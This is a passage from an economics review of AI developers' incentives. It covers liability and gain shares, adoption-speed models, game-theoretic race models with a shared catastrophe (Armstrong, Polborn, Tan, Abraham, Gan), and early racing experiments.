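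His figure averages over all productivity growth, including improvements that no company could have patented or kept secret, so a company with a distinctive product may keep more. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) covers listed American companies that had applied for patents. Research by one company can help others that work on similar technology and hurt those that sell similar products. After allowing for both effects, the paper estimated that an extra dollar of research earned society a return of 58%, of which the company received 14 percentage points, or about a quarter.

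In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers imagine that a country stops innovating for one year and then resumes where it left off. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP on research and development, and its income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, so a pause would save 2.7% of one year's GDP but leave income 1.8% lower in every later year than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth 36% of a year's GDP, or 13 times the saving. The ratio is lower if growth also depends on other activities, such as starting new businesses, though Jones and Summers argue that it would still be high.

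### What AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, on top of what they pay. The leading AI companies earned about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, which is at most 8% of the value that American consumers received. Using American revenue alone, Collis had earlier estimated that consumers got about 93% of the gains in 2024. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the same team updates its estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The increase came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

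The total depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user would give up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it that little, the total would be only $16 billion. But 12% would not give it up even for $500, so the true total could be higher than the estimate. The question was also hypothetical, so nobody had to go without AI. The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, which is an important omission. Anthropic alone took in more than $14.2 billion from all its customers in the third quarter of 2026.

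Competition limits what developers can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens (roughly, pieces of words), with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. The OECD found that prices had fallen and the number of developers had grown. A developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals could charge each customer close to what the model was worth to them, and so keep a larger share of the gains.

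### Where the answer flips

In the base model, a developer is too cautious when it bears a larger share of the losses than it keeps of the gains. Suppose a new AI model would bring $1 trillion of benefits, of which the developer keeps 2%, or $20 billion. The developer is worth $500 billion and has to pay for any harm up to that amount.

| Harm if things go wrong | Developer's loss share | Developer's cutoff | Society's cutoff | Result |
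|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 17% | 91% | developer too cautious |
| $5 trillion | 10% | 3.8% | 17% | developer too cautious |
| $25 trillion | 2% | 3.8% | 3.8% | cutoffs agree |
| $500 trillion | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.2% | developer too willing |

If the harm is $5 trillion and the risk is 10%, the launch has an expected net benefit to society of $400 billion, but the developer expects to lose $32 billion and does not launch. This is the strongest argument that developers are too slow, because they would risk ruin for a project whose benefits go almost entirely to other people.

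The answer flips where the harm equals the developer's assets divided by its gain share. That point moves a long way if victims have trouble collecting. The clinic in the computer-worm example had a 12% chance of winning its case. If that were the chance of making the developer pay at all, the flip would come much sooner:

| Gain share | Flip if the developer always pays what it can | Flip if there is a 12% chance that it pays |
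|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 8% | $6.3 trillion | $750 billion |
| 25% | $2 trillion | developer too willing at any size |

The argument that developers will be too cautious holds only if they capture a small share of the benefits and courts make them pay for the harm they cause. Extinction is far beyond what courts can deter, so only the fear of their own death restrains the people at the company.

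As the base model showed, a developer that is too cautious about launching can still spend too little on safety. A small gain share makes this underspending slightly worse, because part of the reward for making an AI model safer is the profit from launching it.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of liability can discourage useful innovation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But AI developers do not seem deterred. Anthropic has made enormous commitments for computing power, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected to keep very little of the value it creates.

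One explanation is that a developer also gains by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose a new model creates $100 billion of new value, and the developer keeps $5 billion of it but also takes $15 billion of profit from a competitor. It gains $20 billion in total, a gain share of 20%, although it captured only 5% of the new value. Lucking and colleagues found that across American industry such losses to rivals were smaller than the benefits to other companies, but the evidence on races, discussed later, suggests that AI may be different.

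### How fast to adopt

The base model allows only one decision, but a society can also start small and learn from the results. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back and continue to suffer damage. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. The best plan is to adopt the technology first where it would do the least damage, and elsewhere as confidence grows.

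In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and one that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

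In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and if its future benefits are enormous, a few years' delay loses relatively little. When they assume instead that the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Actual adoption has been much quicker than in their example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that 56% of American adults used generative AI by late 2025, though this figure counts people, while the example counts sectors.

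Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that each company keeps everything its sector produces, a gain share of 100%. Companies in their model adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage. The assumption rules out the excessive caution that Nordhaus's estimate would suggest.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans assumes instead that people discover hidden harm only through use, and that wider adoption makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it is harmful and also does $400 billion of damage in each period of use. Using it for one period loses $40 billion on average. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. The 65% chance that it is harmless and brings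 another $100 billion in the second period adds $65 billion on average, so trying it is worth $25 billion overall.

If both periods count equally, the prospect of learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 25% to 40%. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a sign error and would allow 67%, at which the trial would lose $133 billion.)

The answer changes if nobody can stop using AI once they have started. At a 35% chance of harm, using it in both periods would lose $80 billion on average, and even a small trial would not be worthwhile. At 20%, immediate full adoption would be worth $40 billion, but starting with two thirds of the economy and expanding only if no harm appeared would be worth about $47 billion.

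Gans traces the two papers' disagreement about delay to these assumptions about learning. If people learn about the danger at the same speed whatever they do, early use teaches them nothing extra and gives them no reason to hurry. The papers agree about reversibility. If every sector in Acemoglu and Lensman's model could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In Gans's model, the prospect of learning more never justifies slowing down adoption that people can reverse. If they cannot reverse it, the need to learn through use can justify a partial trial at most.

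A limited release can provide some of the information that a full release would, at less risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the chance of learning about a model's dangers rises quickly with the first few users. If a million testers were certain to reveal the dangers, 10,000 might have a 10% or a 63% chance of doing so, depending on how informative small tests are. When small tests are informative, there is less need to release a model to everyone to learn whether it is safe.

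Most ordinary harms are at least partly reversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and compensate its customers. A developer that victims can sue, and that keeps only a few percent of the benefits, may well be too cautious about such products, and wider use would expose their faults sooner. Some ordinary harms are harder to undo, though. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

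Both arguments for speed fail when the harm is irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. If a catastrophe results, the developer can pay for only a small part of the damage, so its share of the losses is probably smaller than its share of the gains. Learning from experience is also worth much less when the first mistake may cause a pandemic, and it is worth nothing after extinction.

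All three adoption models assume that damage grows with the number of users or sectors, which is reasonable for misinformation or bad advice. But one user could be enough to start a pandemic, so releasing a dangerous model to 1% of the public might remove much less than 99% of the risk. For this kind of risk, who the users are matters more than how many there are. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through a project called Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as a way to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

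## Race models with a shared catastrophe

A developer with no rivals can keep a dangerous AI model off the market by not releasing it, but one with rivals might hold back, lose the profits and face the same danger anyway because a competitor releases something similar. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

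### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly determined capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI works as intended equals its safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 therefore has a 70% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

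A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0, teams do not care who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 0.6. To stay ahead, the stronger team can then set its safety level no higher than 0.3. It wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If its capability lead had been 0.6, the chance would have been 40%.

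The calculation is different if no team knows even its own capability. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*. Let *e* be the enmity and *μ* the highest possible capability. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *t* raises its chance of winning by *t*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *tse*/*μ*. The cut matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it costs *t*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

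*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Having more rivals or more hostile ones therefore lowers safety, while a wider range of capabilities raises it, because cutting corners then does less to decide the race. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
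| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60% in the top row to 20%. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger generally increases as teams know more about each other, though they found some exceptions when enmity was low.

### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Part of that conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in research. In their game between two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the game becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues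 studied.

Learning about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters more, closely matched states have much less reason to cut corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

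Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable figures might have prevented that rush. Earlier, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite had the opposite effect. It showed Americans that they were in a close race, and they sped up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their theory, and both concern speed and spending more than safety, so they are weak evidence for it.

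The paper suggests that a lead is most decisive late in a race, or when a new technology improves on an existing one, because researchers then know what their efforts will achieve. AI developers may be in that position now, if they can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power. Publishing their progress could then make a close race more dangerous.

### The least careful developer sets the risk

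In both of these games, only the winner's technology can normally cause a disaster. Polborn instead assumes that every player deploys a technology and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but everyone suffers the catastrophe if any player's restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

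Suppose two developers have looseness levels of 10 and 8, and their chances of winning are proportional to the squares of these numbers. The stricter one has a 39% chance (64 out of 164). If it also loosens to 10, its chance rises to 50% and the danger stays the same, because its rival's looseness already determines the danger. It has no reason to remain stricter, so in equilibrium all the developers are equally loose.

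From that point, any further loosening adds danger. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, losing the race 0 and winning it 0.1, so that each dislikes a catastrophe ten times as much as it likes winning. If one of the two loosens by another 1%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.5%, which is worth 0.0005 to it. If it caused a catastrophe, it would lose 1.05, of which 1 is the catastrophe itself and 0.05 is the value of its even chance of winning. It therefore gains by loosening unless doing so lowers everyone's chance of survival by at least 0.0005/1.05, or 0.048 percentage points.

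Polborn's general condition for players to stop short of the loosest possible setting is

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × *απ*/(1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*

Here *N* is the number of players, *π* is the value of the prize, and *α* is the decisiveness, the power to which looseness counts (2 in the example). The right side, *ε*, is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls for each 1% of loosening. The larger the left side, the harder restraint is to sustain. Polborn also works out the resulting chance of catastrophe for the case where danger rises in proportion to looseness. With a prize of 0.1, the results are:

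| Players | Left side, decisiveness 2 | Chance of catastrophe, decisiveness 2 | Chance of catastrophe, decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 4.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.0% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 21% |

At a decisiveness of 30, being 1% looser than a single equal rival raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. That is enough to make both accept a 42% chance of catastrophe, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.39. If both had kept the danger close to zero, each would have expected 0.05. A lone developer in this game would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Even in the base model, where a developer has to take the risk to get the prize, a lone developer would accept at most a 9% chance of catastrophe.

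This condition depends only on the player who values winning most. If one developer values the prize at 0.1 and the others at 0.01, they all end up as loose as if everyone valued it at 0.1. The figures in the table are also the best case, because if all the players are at the loosest setting, none of them gains by tightening alone and they can get stuck there.

Polborn assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing, which is reasonable for a decision to skip a month of testing but not for a decision to spend billions on a larger model. Polborn notes that when pushing ahead is expensive, players who care much less about winning may stay behind the others.

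### Why the loss can cancel out

The developers in Polborn's model still have some reason to fear a catastrophe, since any of them can make it more likely. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the players' decisions. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

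Let *V* be the value of the prize and *S* the follower's share of it. The AI is safe with probability *q*. Deploying it costs the leader *I*, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better when

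*V* > *I*/(*q*(1 − 2*S*))

Suppose the follower gets 10% of the prize, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 1,000. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 10/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 16. But the leader expects to lose money unless the prize is worth at least (10 + 200)/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 292. If the prize is 100, the leader expects to lose 138 and the follower 192, so each would rather lead, although together they expect to lose 330. Tan calls the range between 16 and 292 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as bad, players would still deploy for any prize above about 16, but the leader would need a prize of about 569 to break even.

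Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch its missiles can expect peace, so the value of waiting is about zero. With the same odds and costs, and if the attacker took the whole prize, a first strike would make sense only for a prize above 263. That threshold rises with the damage a war would do. In the AGI race, a player who waits is still exposed to the danger from its rival's AI.

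A player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first reduces its expected loss by a tenth of 1,000, or 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The gain grows with *D*, so the people who most fear a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

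### Would the rival go ahead anyway?

The loss cancels only if holding back leaves the total risk unchanged. In Tan's game, a player that does not deploy expects its rival to do so at once, with an AI that is just as dangerous. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability *r*, and that otherwise nobody would deploy and both would get zero. A player then does better by deploying when

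*V* > (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*D*)/(*q*(1 − *S* − *rS*))

The expected loss is back in the formula, multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back. With the other numbers unchanged, the prize at which a player deploys is:

| Chance that the rival would deploy | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 46 | 77 |
| 50% | 162 | 309 |
| 0% | 292 | 569 |

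Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back almost triples the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile. A developer that is certain its rivals will never stop will ignore the shared loss, even if it is wrong about them.

Delay can matter even if the rival is sure to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that safety improves with the time spent on research, but his comparison gives leader and follower the same chance of safety. If the rival needed another year, and a year of research raised the chance of a safe AI from 80% to 85%, the player would deploy only for a prize above about 94. The delay would have to be substantial, because a rival who deployed the following week would have learned almost nothing more about safety.

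The second-placed player may not deploy at all. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a game between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader with a large lead could then hold back for a while without the laggard deploying instead. The laboratory game mentioned earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that laggards would wait, because players who fell behind took more risks.

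Tan's race also depends on the first player taking almost everything. If the follower got 40% of the prize instead of 10%, players would deploy at 63 instead of 16, and at an equal split they would have no reason to go first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that first-mover advantages do not always exist, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also noted that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Tan expects AGI to be different because it could give its owner military and economic dominance. That might happen, but it is an assumption, and the case for ignoring the catastrophe depends heavily on it.

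### When a large loss makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Tan. In its game, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by taking resources away from safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

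Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. One country's expected payoffs are:

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, accelerating pays whatever the other country does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best choice leaves both worse off. With a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too, because accelerating would reduce its payoff from 60 to 46. Restraint by both countries is stable when

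(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up while its rival does not, which is 16 in the example. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes cooperation easier, as long as each country expects the other to cooperate. Root (2026) likewise concluded in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative catastrophic risk to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

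The cancellation Tan describes also appears in this game. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30, because it will bear that loss either way. Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium, even when mutual restraint is also stable and better for everyone. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their game describes the time before a race begins, whereas in his game the rival is already racing. The disagreement is mostly about what a developer should expect its rivals to do.

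The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple test for when restraint by both sides is stable. It responds to people who say the race cannot be stopped, including a commentator who argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If the rival pauses, a developer that builds alone faces the same bet as in the base model, where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the developer's loss from a catastrophe. The developer therefore prefers to pause too when the risk is above its cutoff, *W*/(*W* + *D*).

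If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable at any risk of catastrophe above 10%. A rival does not raise that cutoff as long as it can be trusted to pause. If the rival builds, a developer does better by building too unless catastrophe is certain.

That last result can change if the loser's AI is also dangerous. In the discussion below the post, the writer points out that pausing can then be best whatever the rival does. Suppose each of two AIs has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and losing the race is as bad as winning is good. A developer that joins a rival's race gains (1 − *p*)*W* in expectation because it has an even chance of winning, but it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*D* in expected losses. It should stay out when *p* exceeds *W*/*D*, which is about 11% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The loss from a catastrophe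 no longer cancels out of the comparison, because joining adds a second dangerous AI.

### Restraint over time

Developers make decisions repeatedly, so they can respond to what their rivals did before. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a game of many rounds, in each of which AGI might or might not arrive. Until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when the careful country earns more from ordinary AI in each round than it would by accelerating, by a margin of at least

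*a*/(1 − *a*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

In the example with a shared cost of 10, the bracket equals 6. The margin then needs to be only 0.67 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but 6 if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as people come to expect AGI soon. Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries agree that any acceleration will make both accelerate from then on. While AGI remains distant, that threat can sustain restraint even if a country could earn more in the short run by accelerating alone, provided that the countries can detect cheating and that both do better from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both accelerate.

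*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has advanced beyond it. Firms are more likely to keep pace with safety when the danger is greater, when safety improves faster and when they care more about the future. But in some conditions they race at full speed forever, and this can happen even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can move. This result assumes that firms count only their own losses, and restraint would be easier if they also counted some of society's.

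Secrecy could make a one-off race safer, but it is a problem here. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a similar game by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. A developer cannot reward a rival's restraint without seeing it. The best amount of openness may therefore depend on whether developers have a working agreement. Learning that a rival is close behind can lead a developer to speed up if there is no agreement, but the same information lets each side check that the other is complying if there is one.

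### Two rivals or many

The games give conflicting answers about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous:

| Source | Whose technology can cause the catastrophe | Effect of adding rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Usually more danger |
| Polborn | Anyone's | Two rivals are the worst case |
| Tan | The first to deploy | The loss still cancels |
| Abraham and colleagues | Either country's, if it accelerates | Not studied |

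Armstrong and colleagues reach different results from Polborn mainly because their models differ on who can cause the catastrophe. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's AI is dangerous. Each of five equal teams has a 20% chance that its carelessness matters, so it worries less about cutting corners than it would with one rival. In Polborn's model, every player's technology is dangerous, so a reckless developer faces all the danger it creates whether or not it wins. As more rivals join, a small advantage is also less likely to decide the race, so developers have less to gain from recklessness.

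Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risk, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. At an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. With capabilities between 0 and 1, the same change raises the chance from 56% to 72%.

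Polborn's result requires the prize to be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, which is plausible. It also assumes that the most eager player's desire to win stays the same as others join, but a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually eager. Suppose that, at a decisiveness of 2, three more developers join a race between two that value the prize at 0.1. If one of the newcomers values it at 0.2, the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.5% to 5.8%. If all three value it at 0.1, the chance falls to 3.0%.

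More rivals also make it harder to believe that holding back will achieve anything. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that they all join is 90% with one rival but only 59% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that, in a game by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources toward speed.

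Polborn's assumption seems closer to reality for misuse, because several developers release capable models and a criminal needs only the least guarded one. The assumption that only the winner matters fits a race in which the first very powerful AI could prevent the others from being built. Which assumption holds affects merger policy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. In Polborn's game, however, merging five equally eager developers into two would raise the danger, while merging all five into one would remove it.

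## Estimates and experiments on racing

The race models show how competition could push developers to take more risk, but their numbers are only illustrative. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Anthropic would move without rivals, so researchers have relied on calibrated models and games with volunteers.

### How much faster rivals go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, compares three competing developers with three that follow a common rule, as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. A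 year of safety research cuts the danger of every later stage by almost two thirds.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out what all of them stood to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

Competing developers go too fast for two reasons. Each hopes to win the prize by arriving earlier, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from this because someone wins the prize anyway. Speeding up also endangers all three developers, but each counts only its own loss.

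Suppose one of three developers considers a month's delay. The delay would reduce the value of its expected profits by 0.25% because they would arrive later, and by another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. It would remove only a third of the danger that a joint delay would remove, because its rivals would carry on. The developer therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3% (from 25% to 27%, for example). If a common rule delayed all three, a gain of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

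Gan works out what happens when either cause is missing, for a race that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and for one that carries 25%:

| Causes at work | Survival gain that justifies a month's delay (75% case) | Computing power spent on capabilities (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (25% case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and external harm | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
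| Prize only | 2.8% | 3.1% | 33% | about 8% |
| External harm only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% | about 10% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% | 4% |

In Gan's more dangerous case, competition adds 69 percentage points of risk. If he removes the prize first, 63 of those points disappear, and the prize seems to explain 91% of the excess. If he removes the external harm first, 42 points disappear, leaving 27, or 39%, for the prize. The average of the two orders is 65%. The prize's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. The prize makes a developer's loss from a month's delay 11 times as large, and the external harm then triples the safety gain the developer demands for delaying, so together they raise that requirement 33-fold.

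In the 25% case, competition adds 21 points. The prize accounts for 69% of that increase if it is counted before the external harm and 20% if it is counted after. The average is 44%, so the external harm matters slightly more.

The common rule's 0.06% share of computing power would slow development rather than halt it, lengthening the period from 18 months to 69. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end 0.06% of a developer's computing power would exceed all it owned at the start. A government might not tolerate such a long delay. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the best version would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

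### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. The same example includes a safety regime that would cut the risk to 40%, and he uses that figure to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. He also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capabilities, and then picks the prize sensitivity that makes this split their best choice.

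Developers in the model accept a great deal of danger. Impatience and external harm can account for only a little of it, so Gan attributes the rest to the prize. The more dangerous he assumes AI to be, the stronger the prize must be to explain the same speed, which is why the prize explains less in the 25% case.

A developer might also race because it thinks the danger is small. Gan calculates that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers put more than half of their computing power into capabilities even with no prize for speed. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume development at full speed. Developers might therefore invest this heavily in capabilities because they compete fiercely in a very dangerous industry, or because they sincerely believe the risk is 10%, even without competition.

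Gan counts only the harm that developers do to one another as external harm, leaving out everyone else's losses and the benefits to customers. The common rule is the pace that suits three companies. The public might want a slower pace, or a faster one if delay held up cures for disease. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the size of the moral hazard.

The benefit of slowing down also depends on progress in safety research. Without that progress, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and even developers under a common rule would not do it.

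### More developers, and open research

In the 75% case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53% with two developers and rises to 81% with four or five, each of which spends everything it can on capabilities. Polborn found the opposite, because in his game the most reckless developer creates all the danger, however many rivals it has. In Gan's model each developer creates only its share, so a newcomer gives the others less reason to slow down. Gan holds the total danger at a given speed constant as developers join. When he lets each newcomer add danger, developers may race less hard, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one developer to five.

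One developer's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to 0.06%, the others would cut the share of their computing power used for capabilities from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. Requiring more safety work would also help much less than the common rule. If every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54%. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it could help only by increasing safety work.

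Gan finds that if developers published all capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the prize would give them no reason to hurry. A developer that held back would delay all three developers and make them safer by the same proportion, so it would weigh safety against delay as the common rule does.

Real publication is slower and less complete. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and it can withhold its best ideas. Gan also warns that foreign rivals would read the results. His model treats the danger as loss of control, so it leaves out the risk that criminals could also read them.

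### When taking the risk is better for the racers

One of the few laboratory tests of racing builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, teams tend to copy whichever approach earns more. A team that skips precautions is *s* times as fast as one that takes them, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out its earnings.

Suppose the prize for finishing is much larger than anything the teams earn on the way. Two careful teams share it. Two unsafe teams also share it, and they finish *s* times as quickly, so it is worth *s* times as much per unit of time, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Care is better for both when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means

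*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

A careful team that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize, however. Averaged over one careful and one unsafe rival, an unsafe team earns 3*s*(1 − *p*) times as much as a careful one. Copying therefore favours care only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

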